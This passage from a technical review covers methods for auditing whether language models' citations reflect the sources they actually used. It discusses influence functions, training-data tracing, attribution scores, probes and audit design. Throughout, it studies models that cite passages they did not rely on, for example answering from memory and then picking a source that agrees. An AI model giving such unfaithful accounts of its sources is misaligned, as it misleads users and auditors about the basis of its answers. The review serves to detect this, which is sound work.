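- **Middle layers**, roughly 10 to 20, contain many parts that each contribute a little. Disrupting head 8 in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%.
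- **Later parts**, including the MLP in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 24, act at the end of the answer and raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop.

Citations were much easier to disrupt than to restore, which suggests that several conditions have to hold at once. Matching names seems to be one of them, but in these prompts the relevant document contained both the name and the answer. Testing a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would separate the two. If the model cited it as readily as the original, that would be strong evidence that the name matters more than the answer.

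### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss then scaled the outputs of the parts they had identified. Multiplying one set by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations. Multiplying another set by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 citations of irrelevant documents, but slightly reduced the accuracy of the answers. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the suppression rate runs from about 42% to 87%.

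These interventions show that the parts influence citing, but not that they distinguish faithful citations from unfaithful ones. When the researchers strengthened the parts across the whole dataset, the model cited relevant documents more often, but it also cited irrelevant ones slightly more often. Weakening the parts reduced both. The parts therefore behave more like a control on how often the model cites than a record of which document it used. The spurious citations also pointed to documents that didn't support the answer, so suppressing them doesn't show that the method would remove a supported citation that the model had added after answering from memory.

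Strengthening the same parts on 6,808 harder questions, which required several documents, raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. This suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to simple questions about one document, but the model still failed nearly every time.

The most important gap is still that van Dort and Heuss did not map the circuit that produces the answer. Their evidence that answering and citing are separate processes is that swapping the activation at the answer had little effect on the citation. But if the model knew the answer from memory, it could have represented it similarly in both runs. Swapping two similar activations would have had little effect even if the citation depended on them.

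To show that the processes are separate, researchers would need to identify the parts of the model that take the answer from the document and test whether changing them also changes the citation. They would also need to trace the connections between parts, since patching shows where an activation matters but not the path by which it affects the output.

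## Tracing an answer to training data

When a model without a search tool cites a real source that was not in the prompt, it could have relied on that source only through training. Deleting passages from the prompt therefore can't show whether it did. An auditor would need to know whether the model would have answered differently if its developers had left the source out of the training data.

### Retraining without the document

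The direct way to test whether a document influenced an answer is to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Each run takes about as much computation as the original training, and ranking all the documents by influence would take a separate run for each. The training data of one open model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contains 3.2 billion documents.

A single comparison may not settle the question either. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated stretches of training from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, and got different results. They attribute this to how training splits the work across processors. An auditor would therefore need several runs with the document and several without it.

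Nadkarni and colleagues used a version of the test that needs less computation on two OLMo 2 models. They started from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) from just before the model learned certain facts, such as the capital of France. They then replaced the relevant documents in the next stretch of data and resumed training. When they replaced every document that mentioned both names in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but required changing 17% to 44% of the documents.

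Removing one document from the training data will often change nothing because other documents contain the same information, just as deleting one of two duplicate passages from a prompt changes nothing. Models can even work out some facts after the only document containing them is removed. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) has a category for facts that appear in only one Wikipedia article but that a model still predicts correctly after retraining without it.

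### Influence functions

An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a document from its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that the derivation starts by giving one document slightly more weight in training.

Let $L(z_i, \theta)$ be the loss on document $z_i$, which measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts its text. Training looks for the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ documents. If document $z$ gets an extra weight $\varepsilon$, the best weights shift to $\theta_\varepsilon$, where the slope of the new total is zero:

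$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla L(z_i, \theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ shows how the weights start to move:

$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Removing the document amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the loss on an answer $q$ changes by about

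$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(q, \theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

A positive result means that the answer would be less probable without the document.

The estimate can be very close to the true change, as in a model with a single weight. Suppose training sets that weight to the average of 100 numbers by minimising half the squared distance to each. The average is 5, and someone removes a 9. The gradient for that number is $5 - 9 = -4$ and $H$ is 1, so the formula predicts that the average falls by 0.04. The true drop is $4/99$, or about 0.0404.

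Language models don't meet the conditions that make this example work. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, where the loss surface curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train a language model that far, and the surface is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual mathematical fixes make the formula computable, but it then estimates something other than the effect of removing training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data.

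### Comparing gradients

The formula also takes too much computation for a large model. With 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The simplest solution is to ignore the Hessian and take the dot product of the gradients for the document and the answer. The document's gradient shows how training on it would move the weights. If the answer's gradient points in a similar direction, training on the document makes the answer more probable.

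TrackStar, a method by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, adds several corrections:

1. It divides each component of the gradient by its typical size, so that a few extreme components don't dominate.
2. It compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. It applies an approximate Hessian, which also reduces components that all the test questions share, such as their common wording.
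4. It scales the result to length 1, because long documents tend to have large gradients whatever their content.

The score is the dot product of the two processed gradients, $\bar{G}(z) \cdot \bar{G}(q)$. TrackStar processes each document once and can then reuse the result for any question. For the 365 million passages in Chang and colleagues' main experiment, the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

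### Whether influential documents state the fact

Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on those passages and tested it on 5,415 facts. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with TrackStar and ten with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. They also tried Gecko, which compares texts by meaning. They used an entailment model to check whether each passage stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

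| Method | Facts with a top-ten passage that states them | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Word matching was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found affected the model more. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar found.

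Many of the influential passages supported a guess without stating the fact. For the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Other influential passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast advertisement that turned up for a question about where Cadillac was founded. The influential passages stated the fact more often as model size and training time increased.

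The influence test favours TrackStar because TrackStar compares gradients, which is a way of predicting the effect of one more training step. The test also measures what would strengthen the answer now, which may differ from what taught the model the fact. A model that learned a fact early and now predicts it confidently learns little from another sentence stating it. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason the most common facts had fewer matching passages among the top results.

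Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a related flaw in the scores themselves. They trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that EK-FAC, a method with a closer approximation of the Hessian, ranked at the top fell from 70% to 45%. For TRAK, another gradient method, it fell from about 90% to under 10%. The evidence in a document usually lay in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole text diluted it. The standard loss made this worse, because its gradient for a token with probability $p$ is

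$$\nabla L_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

If the model gives the crucial word a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the standard loss for that word is a hundredth the size of the log-odds gradient. Switching to log-odds and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

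They also checked the log-odds version by removing the top-ranked documents from another dataset and retraining. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 40% using TRAK's new ranking and by 8% using its old one. This is better evidence of influence than an extra training step because it shows what happens when the documents are removed. The result also suggests that part of the mismatch Chang and colleagues found comes from errors in the scores.

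Sindlinger and colleagues chose their test facts by training small models with and without the sentences behind each fact. They kept only the facts that the model got right with those sentences and wrong without them. At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for a model trained on Wikipedia mentioned both names in the fact, and 35% did for a model trained on a broader collection. With one method on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the names. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably rank highly because scaling every gradient to the same length gives a single name more weight in a short text.

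Those percentages may leave out some relevant sentences. For less common names, Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two names, and some of those may have helped the model learn the fact. This would agree with Nadkarni and colleagues' finding that models learn facts partly from documents that don't contain both names.

### Searching the training data for exact words

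OLMoTrace, a tool for the OLMo models, searches the full training data for the words of an answer, without using gradients. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. The search is fast because the index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, like a dictionary.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps those least likely to occur by chance. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation. In one example, a model wrote that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found documents containing those exact words and linked to the original web pages.

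Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the date from many other pages that phrase it differently, and a matching page may be wrong. Exact matching also misses sources that the model paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a long piece of code was enough to stop the true source from ranking first.

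OLMoTrace joins overlapping matches into one highlighted passage, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the joined text may not appear in any document. The paper's variant, SimpleTrace, joins matches only if the combined text also occurs in the training data.

### Training a model to name its documents

Developers can also teach a model to name its training documents. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, continued the training of Qwen-2.5 models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and fictional documents. In passive indexing, the simpler version, they added the title at the end of each text. In active indexing, they also trained on questions and answers written from the documents by other language models. Some gave a title and asked for facts, while others gave an answer with the titles of its sources. A final stage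 taught the models to cite titles when answering without documents in the prompt. The models could choose only from the list of real titles, so they couldn't invent one.

The table gives citation precision for the model with 7 billion weights.

| Source documents | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
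| Fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Active indexing improved citations greatly, but at least two thirds were still wrong by these measures. The results for papers and fictional documents slightly understate accuracy, because only one title counted as correct. In a check on the fictional documents, 7% of answers cited a different document that also supported them.

Huang and colleagues argue that when a model trained this way reproduces a title, the title is evidence of both support and "data lineage", meaning where the model learned the fact. Their own results give several reasons to doubt that the title is evidence of lineage.

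A model can produce a document's title without having learned the fact from that document. Without indexing, the same model reached 20.0% precision on the Wikipedia questions, probably because a Wikipedia article's title is often the name of its subject. In another example, the model gave the correct date for the last game of Copenhagen's basketball season but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", which doesn't contain the date.

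A model trained only on the fictional documents still cited correctly about 40% of the time when many other titles resembled the question and answer more closely than the correct title did. This is good evidence that it had learned which facts go with which titles and wasn't relying on resemblance alone.

But the model can use that knowledge to pick a source after it has an answer. When Huang and colleagues supplied the question and the correct answer, the model ranked the right title first in 66.4% of cases, compared with 54.2% when it used its own answers. The model had not produced the supplied answers, so naming the right document can't show how it would have reached them.

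A model that had never trained on the fictional documents still answered 24.2% of the questions about them correctly, compared with 31.9% after active indexing, so many of the answers were apparently easy to guess. Fictional documents should be the best case for the lineage claim, since the model can't have read about their contents anywhere else. To show that a cited document influenced an answer, researchers would have to train the model without that document or anything generated from it, then see whether the answer changed.

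### What an auditor can conclude

Without access to the training data, an auditor can check whether a source cited from memory exists and supports the statement. Dates can sometimes rule out reliance, because a document written after training ended can't have influenced the answer. The auditor can also ask the model about obscure details that appear only in that source. Correct answers would suggest the model trained on the document or a copy, but not that it used it for this statement. In most cases the auditor should record reliance as "cannot be determined".

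An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the cited document. If neither the document nor a copy appears at any stage of training, the model did not rely on it directly. The model may have learned both the claim and the reference from another text that cites it. If the document does appear, the auditor can look for other documents that make the same claim. If the claim is hard to guess and appears only in the cited document, that is strong circumstantial evidence that the model relied on it. If hundreds of documents make the claim, the cited one probably made little difference on its own.

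An auditor who also has the model's weights can use influence scores to decide which documents to examine, but should choose the method before seeing the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Testing the effect of removing documents requires even more access. Nadkarni and colleagues needed saved checkpoints, the internal state of the training algorithm and the data in its original order, which few developers publish.

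## How accurately attribution scores identify the source used

Attribution scores could be used to check the sources a model cites. If the model cites one passage and the score points to another, an auditor might conclude that the citation is unfaithful. This works only if the score is accurate. The largest comparison of these scores tested them on the simpler question of whether an answer came from any of the passages or from the model's memory. Given one answer of each kind, the best scores identified the one from memory about 79% of the time, while scores for individual passages did so 59% to 67% of the time.

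### Ten methods on the same claims

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge compared ten methods on claims whose origin they had already established by replacing a number in the passages. The table gives the average AUROC across their six models.

| What the method measures | Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's probabilities when it gets the passages, at the disputed word | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.79 |
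| | Change in entropy | 0.79 |
| The same change, over the whole sentence | ConSens | 0.70 |
| | Sentence likelihood | 0.67 |
| Effect of individual passages | Sufficiency | 0.67 |
| | Leave-one-out, summed over passages | 0.62 |
| | Leave-one-out, highest passage | 0.61 |
| | Necessity | 0.59 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | Entailment | 0.51 |
| Preference between memory and passages | TrustMargin | 0.46 |

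Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H(P) = -\sum_t P(t) \ln P(t)$$

If a model without any passages assigns equal probability to ten possible years, its entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. If adding a passage shifts almost all the probability to one year, the entropy falls to nearly zero. A model that had memorized the year would have low entropy even without the passage, so a small change suggests that the answer came from memory.

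The same comparison works less well over a whole sentence because only one of roughly a dozen tokens contains the disputed number. Focusing on that token improved the AUROC for all six models, but the gain was statistically clear for only three.

The averages weight all models equally, including the smallest, which answered from memory only six times. Without that model, the two best methods average about 0.77. The entropy method did worse on the models that relied on memory most. Its AUROC was 0.83 for the 1.5B Qwen model, 0.74 for the 14B one, and 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B.

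The researchers also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random deletions per claim. Its AUROC was 0.507 (95% interval 0.413 to 0.605), about chance. The labels don't identify which passage the model used, so this result doesn't show that ContextCite fails at its intended task of finding the passages that affect an answer. Copies of the same year in several passages may also have lowered its scores.

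The comparison leaves out methods that use gradients, attention or hidden states, such as MIRAGE. The researchers reimplemented most of the methods other than ContextCite, so the published versions might perform differently.

### Finding and flagging answers from memory

The best results also depend on knowing which word to examine. In the experiment, the software had itself chosen the number, but an auditor of ordinary answers would have to check every number. When Abbas and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668. The answers contained an average of 3.8 candidate numbers, and the method ranked the right one most suspicious 51% of the time, compared with 26% by chance.

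An AUROC also says little about how many warnings would be correct, because answers from memory are rare. If missing one costs $c$ times as much as flagging a passage-based answer by mistake, flagging reduces the total cost only when

$$\text{precision} > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

where precision is the share of flagged answers that really came from memory. With equal costs, more than half the flags must be correct, but precision never exceeded 45% on any model. If a miss costs three times as much, a quarter is enough. Flagging then cut costs by 32% for the 14B model, by 7% for the 1.5B model and by 3% for Llama, with no benefit for the other three.

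### Knowledge and use

The researchers caution mainly that their best signal measures what the model knew, which may differ from what it used. Of the 220 claims where Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages, 13.2% came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the 205 where it couldn't.

Knowing a fact therefore makes an answer from memory more likely, and this alone gives a detector a head start. A test that only asked whether the model could answer unaided would correctly mark 29 of the 35 memory answers, and wrongly mark 191 of the 390 others. Its AUROC would be

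$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{29}{35} + \frac{199}{390}\right) \approx 0.67$$

That beats both sentence-level methods and all four passage-level ones on this model. So a method can score well above chance without any information about how the model produced a particular answer.

It is harder to tell whether a model used a source or its own memory when it already knows the fact. For such facts, the entropy method's AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.651. It was 0.812 for facts the model didn't know, but that figure is based on only six answers from memory.

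When probabilities were calculated only with the passages present, their AUROC was indistinguishable from chance on five of the six models, and the exception was the model with six memory answers. Once a passage gives the year, the model assigns that year a high probability whether or not it could have answered from memory. For an ordinary answer that agrees with both the passage and the model's memory, a small change in entropy shows that the model could have answered from memory, but not that it did.

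### Reading the model's hidden states

Hidden states might contain information that the output probabilities don't. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from hidden states whether a model was using memory or its prompt. To make only one source available in each example, they removed a name from a Wikipedia passage if the model could recall the name, and left it in otherwise.

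The best probes had macro-F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.96 on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class, then averages the two classes. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some but not most of the result. When the prompt contradicted the model's memory, a probe trained without such conflicts still scored 0.77 to 0.81.

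These scores are much higher than those of the output-based methods, but the tests were different. In the training data, the answer appeared in the prompt in every contextual example and in none of the memory examples, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the answer was in the prompt, without detecting whether the model had used it. The conflict test has the same problem, because it counted answers as contextual if they matched the prompt and as memory if they contradicted it.

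Brink and colleagues checked for this shortcut by placing the correct answer in an unrelated paragraph. Their main probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, near chance. The main probe apparently detects more than a matching string, but matching strings still cause it to make errors.

Brink and colleagues also tested questions where the model knew the answer and the passage contained it. The probe classified 87.1% of these answers as contextual, which the researchers take as evidence that it doesn't simply detect stored knowledge. That seems right, but nobody knows which source the model used for those answers. The probe could be detecting that the model used the passage, or only that the answer was in the prompt.

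### Whether a support check can detect reliance

Abbas and colleagues argue that checking whether a cited passage supports an answer can't reveal whether the answer came from memory, because a model that answers from memory first will then pick a passage that agrees. Their entailment model had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 on all six models, where 0.5 is chance. Three other entailment models did little better, and the average AUROC over all 24 results was 0.53.

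The argument is sound when the passages and the model's memory agree, as in the Berlin example, because even a perfect checker could not then tell where the answer came from.

But the experiment tested a different situation, because the checker read the edited passages. The cited passages contained the model's number in none of the 35 cases where Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers that followed the passages. A program that merely searched the cited passages for the number would have had an AUROC of about 0.98:

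$$0.965 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.035) \approx 0.98$$

The entailment model reached only 0.532 on the same cited passages (95% interval 0.415 to 0.646). It gave answers from memory a higher average support score (0.329) than passage-based answers (0.214). The chance-level result therefore seems to come from a weak checker that missed the contradictions. The low average for passage-based answers also points to a weak checker, since nearly all the cited passages contained the number. Some of the answer sentences may have made other claims that their passages didn't support, which would explain part of the low average.

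The failure of four entailment models doesn't prove the structural argument, because all four may respond to the general subject of a passage and overlook a single changed number. Testing the argument would require showing a strong checker the original passages. Those passages contained the original number for every claim, so the checker should perform close to chance if the argument is right.

A support check can find a citation that contradicts its statement, but an auditor who edits the passages can see more directly whether the answer follows the edit.

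### Comparing stated sources with scores

Qi and colleagues had two models with 7 billion weights each, Zephyr and Llama 2, answer open-ended questions with citations. They then removed the citations and used MIRAGE to attribute the same answers. Compared with the models' own citations, MIRAGE raised citation recall from 24.3% to 46.5% and precision from 41.4% to 44.7% for Zephyr. For Llama 2, it raised recall from 19.8% to 29.1% but lowered precision from 37.9% to 26.2%.

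An entailment model judged these citations, so the figures measure whether the cited sources support the text, not whether the models relied on them. The figures also reflect the models' failure to follow instructions. With this kind of prompt, Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences uncited and Llama 2 left 62.4%, which lowers recall regardless of which sources the models used.

Qi and colleagues don't report how often MIRAGE and the models chose the same source, and they examined disagreements only through examples. In one, Zephyr explained how a library deactivates the security strip in a borrowed book but cited nothing, while MIRAGE identified the document that explains this.

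In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer 200 controversial yes-or-no questions, each with about nine documents, and to name the document whose removal would change its decision most. Naphade then removed each document in turn to find the most influential one. The model had named that document for 26% of the questions, compared with roughly 11% for random guessing.

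This is evidence that the model knows little about what influences its answers, but the 26% figure doesn't measure how often the model cites faithfully. Naphade asked the model to predict the effect of an experiment, which is harder than citing the source of a fact. Several documents often made the same argument, so removing one might have had little effect.

The leave-one-out results may also have been noisy. Naphade reports that adding all the documents changed the model's probability of "yes" by an average of only 0.74 percentage points. If every probability changed that little, tiny differences would determine which document ranked first. But individual changes may have been larger. The reported average nearly matches the rise in the mean probability, from 68.1% to 68.8%, so it may be a net change in which increases and decreases cancel out. In a larger test, 12.1% of answers also flipped.

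A single agreement rate also mixes two errors. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures them separately. The omission rate is the share of influential sources that the model doesn't name, and the false-attribution rate is the share of non-influential sources that it does name. Balanced accuracy combines them:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{omission rate} + \text{false-attribution rate}}{2}$$

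A model that names every source, none, or a random selection scores 0.5.

In *ProvenAI*'s example question about Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood, the model had ten documents. It cited one of the eight that registered as influential, so its omission rate is 7/8, and one of the two that didn't, so its false-attribution rate is 1/2. Its balanced accuracy is about 0.31. The median cut-off that Faizan and Alharthi normally use would count at least five of the ten documents as influential, but their system allows only two citations. Even a model that cited the two most influential documents would then have an omission rate of at least 60%.

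*Context or Knowledge* (2026) studied how a model forms such reports by changing its internal representations before it reported whether its answer came from a document or from its own knowledge. Replacing the representation of the document left the report unchanged, but replacing that of the question often changed it. The answer was already in place, so a new document should not change a faithful report. But the effect of the question suggests that the report depends on information the model stored while reading the question. This would fit van Dort and Heuss's finding that a name in the question can carry a signal that triggers a citation.

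### Agreement between attribution methods

Running several attribution methods and trusting the majority may not settle a disagreement, because the methods often produce different rankings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. The study covered six general attribution methods on four benchmarks, not just methods for ranking passages.

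Many such disagreements arise because the methods calculate different quantities, as leave-one-out and the linear model did in the dam example. Before treating a disagreement as informative, an auditor should check that both methods score the same output, divide the text into the same units and delete text in the same way.

Attribution methods can also agree with one another and still be inaccurate. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attribution on internal features of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights, using a film-review sentiment task. In one set of tests, three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But when the researchers changed the features directly, the scores had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effects and didn't reliably predict their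 direction. This setting is far from a large model citing passages, but the results show that similar methods can share the same errors.

The choice of test also affects which method looks best. Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite with TracLLM, another deletion method, on Qwen3-32B. ContextCite better predicted the effects of random deletions on one set of questions (0.90 against 0.67). On their cybersecurity questions, keeping only the passage that TracLLM scored highest preserved 86% of the accuracy gained from all six passages, compared with 57% for ContextCite's top passage. Removing the top passage and keeping the other five reduced the gain by only 25% for TracLLM and 7% for ContextCite, presumably because the other passages or the model's memory could replace it.

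### Reading a disagreement

A high deletion score for an uncited passage is fairly good evidence that the model left out a source it used. The score means that removing the passage made the statement less likely, and other copies of the information or the model's memory of it usually hide a passage's influence rather than make an unused passage look influential. The auditor should still check that the effect is large and concerns the fact itself, since the passage may have affected only the wording.

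For the same reason, a low score for a cited passage is much weaker evidence against the citation. Faizan and Alharthi prove a similar asymmetry for their own measure. If a confident model always picks the most likely token, a changed answer guarantees a real change in the model's probabilities, but such a change can also occur while the answer stays the same.

The auditor can narrow down the explanations for a low score by asking the question without any passages. If the model can still answer, the auditor can't tell whether it relied on the cited passage. If it can't, it probably needed the passages, and the score may be low because other passages contain the same fact or an earlier sentence already stated it. Changing the fact only in the cited passage can provide further evidence, but any other passages that contain the fact will then contradict the cited one.

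Agreement between a citation and an attribution score is stronger evidence that the model used the source when the score measures the effect of deleting the passage. An attention score and a citation could both point to the same passage because it contains a matching name, even if the model took the answer from memory.

Deleting a passage can have little effect even when the model relied on it, and a correct citation of that passage then counts as a false attribution. An omission rate based only on large deletion effects is therefore more trustworthy than a false-attribution rate based on small ones.

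## Designing an audit and interpreting its results

Attribution scores are too inaccurate to settle whether a particular citation is faithful, but they can help an auditor choose which citations to test. For the audit itself, the auditor takes a random sample of citations, has human raters check each source, and edits the sources to see whether the answers change. Most of this requires no access to the model's internals.

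Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that answers staff questions from a collection of guidelines. An auditor collects 143 of its answers, which contain 1,000 citations, or about seven per answer. For 100 of these citations, the assistant did not rely on the source it cited, but the auditor doesn't know this yet.

### Deciding what to count

The auditor first defines the unit to be counted, here one statement paired with one source cited for it. A sentence that cites two guidelines counts as two cases. The choice of unit also determines the denominator, and a change in the denominator caused most of the drop from 25.4% to 16.9% in the estimates by Baethge and Jergas.

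An audit that reports only the share of answers with at least one unfaithful citation can hide the share of citations that are unfaithful. If each citation has an independent 10% chance of being unfaithful, about 52% of answers with seven citations will contain at least one unfaithful citation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a figure with the same problem. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Readers can't calculate the rate per response from that figure, although responses are what users receive.

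The auditor writes down which questions the audit covers and how large the edits to the sources will be. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends this for experiments that alter a model's internal states, where the result can depend heavily on the alteration. One compressed version of a small image classifier matched the original 98% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 56% when the chance was 50%. The results of value substitution also depend on the size of the edit, since models are less likely to follow large edits than small ones.

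Cases also drop out during an audit. Khan and Bhuyan began with 500 questions from QAMPARI, but their base model declined to answer 186, and only 241 of the remaining answers followed the required citation format. Fewer than half of the questions therefore contributed citations. An auditor should report such losses, because the discarded answers may have had worse citations than the rest.

### Drawing the sample

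Twenty of the assistant's 1,000 citations concern drug doses. A random sample of 200 would include about four of these. Even if half the dose citations were unfaithful, there would be a 6% chance that all four passed. The auditor therefore tests all 20 and reports the results separately, then draws a random sample from the full 1,000 to estimate the overall rate of unfaithful citations.

Looking for more failures where the first ones turned up biases the estimate of the overall failure rate, unless the auditor knows how likely each citation was to be chosen and weights the results accordingly. Asiaee describes a way to do this while the audit is running, by drawing some cases from the original distribution and the others from areas where failures are suspected. This did not reduce the number of cases needed in a test where the task was to show that fidelity was below 70%. Plain random sampling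 needed a median of 88 cases, compared with 118 and 201 for two targeted methods.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good also biases the estimate. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often someone checks the results. A simpler option is to fix the sample size and the main measure in advance. Khan and Bhuyan wrote down their main measure before scoring anything, and calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points.

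### Coding support

Two raters independently compare each sampled statement with its source and rate the support as full, partial, none or undetermined. They shouldn't see each other's ratings, the attribution score or the result of the reliance test. If the audit compares several systems, they also shouldn't know which system produced the statement.

A third person then settles the disagreements using written criteria, but keeps the original codes. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, did this. Its two readers differed on 21 reports. In most of these, one reader was unsure and the other had decided, and they reached opposite conclusions on only five. Because the study kept the original readings, its agreement statistic reflects the readers' independent judgments. If they had discussed the cases first, the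 figure would have been higher but less useful for judging how clear the criteria were.

### Testing reliance

Someone who hasn't seen the support codes tests reliance, since knowing that a guideline supports a statement makes it easy to assume that the assistant used it. Suppose the assistant says that staff should repeat a blood test after six weeks, and cites a guideline that says so. The test has four steps:

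1. Run the original question several times with unedited sources and record how often the answer gives six weeks.
2. Change six weeks to eight in every passage that contains the advice, including titles and headings, and run the question again.
3. If the answer still says six weeks, code reliance as "no". If it says eight, restore the other passages and change only the cited one.
4. If the answer says eight again, code reliance as "yes". If it goes back to six, code it as "cannot be determined", because the assistant may have taken the advice from another passage.

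As before, "no" means only that correcting the documents would not have corrected the answer.

The unedited runs are the control. If the assistant leaves out the six-week interval in 10% of them, its absence after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it. In the planting probe, Khan and Bhuyan found that their four test words appeared in 60% to 74% of new answers even when they had not planted them, because the model had chosen those words in the first place. Without a control, an auditor could have mistaken those appearances for effects of planting.

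Some tests will give no clear result. *Cited but Unused* discarded 19% to 24% of its records because the new answer contained neither the original number nor the false one. An audit should report these cases with the others, since dropping them can distort the rate.

### Correcting the rate from a score

The auditor now computes an attribution score for each of the 1,000 citations. The score flags 70% of the citations that the assistant didn't rely on and 20% of those it did.

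| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not relied on | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Relied on | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 250 flags (28%) are correct. The auditor sees only the bottom row and might report that 25% of the citations are unfaithful, two and a half times the true rate of 10%.

If the auditor knows how often the score makes each kind of error, simple algebra corrects the rate. Let $\pi$ be the true share of unfaithful citations, $s_e$ the share of them that the score catches (its sensitivity), and $s_p$ the share of the others that it clears (its specificity). The share it flags is

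$$p = s_e\,\pi + (1 - s_p)(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1} = \frac{0.25 + 0.80 - 1}{0.70 + 0.80 - 1} = 0.10$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers, so an auditor can also use it for an automated support check.

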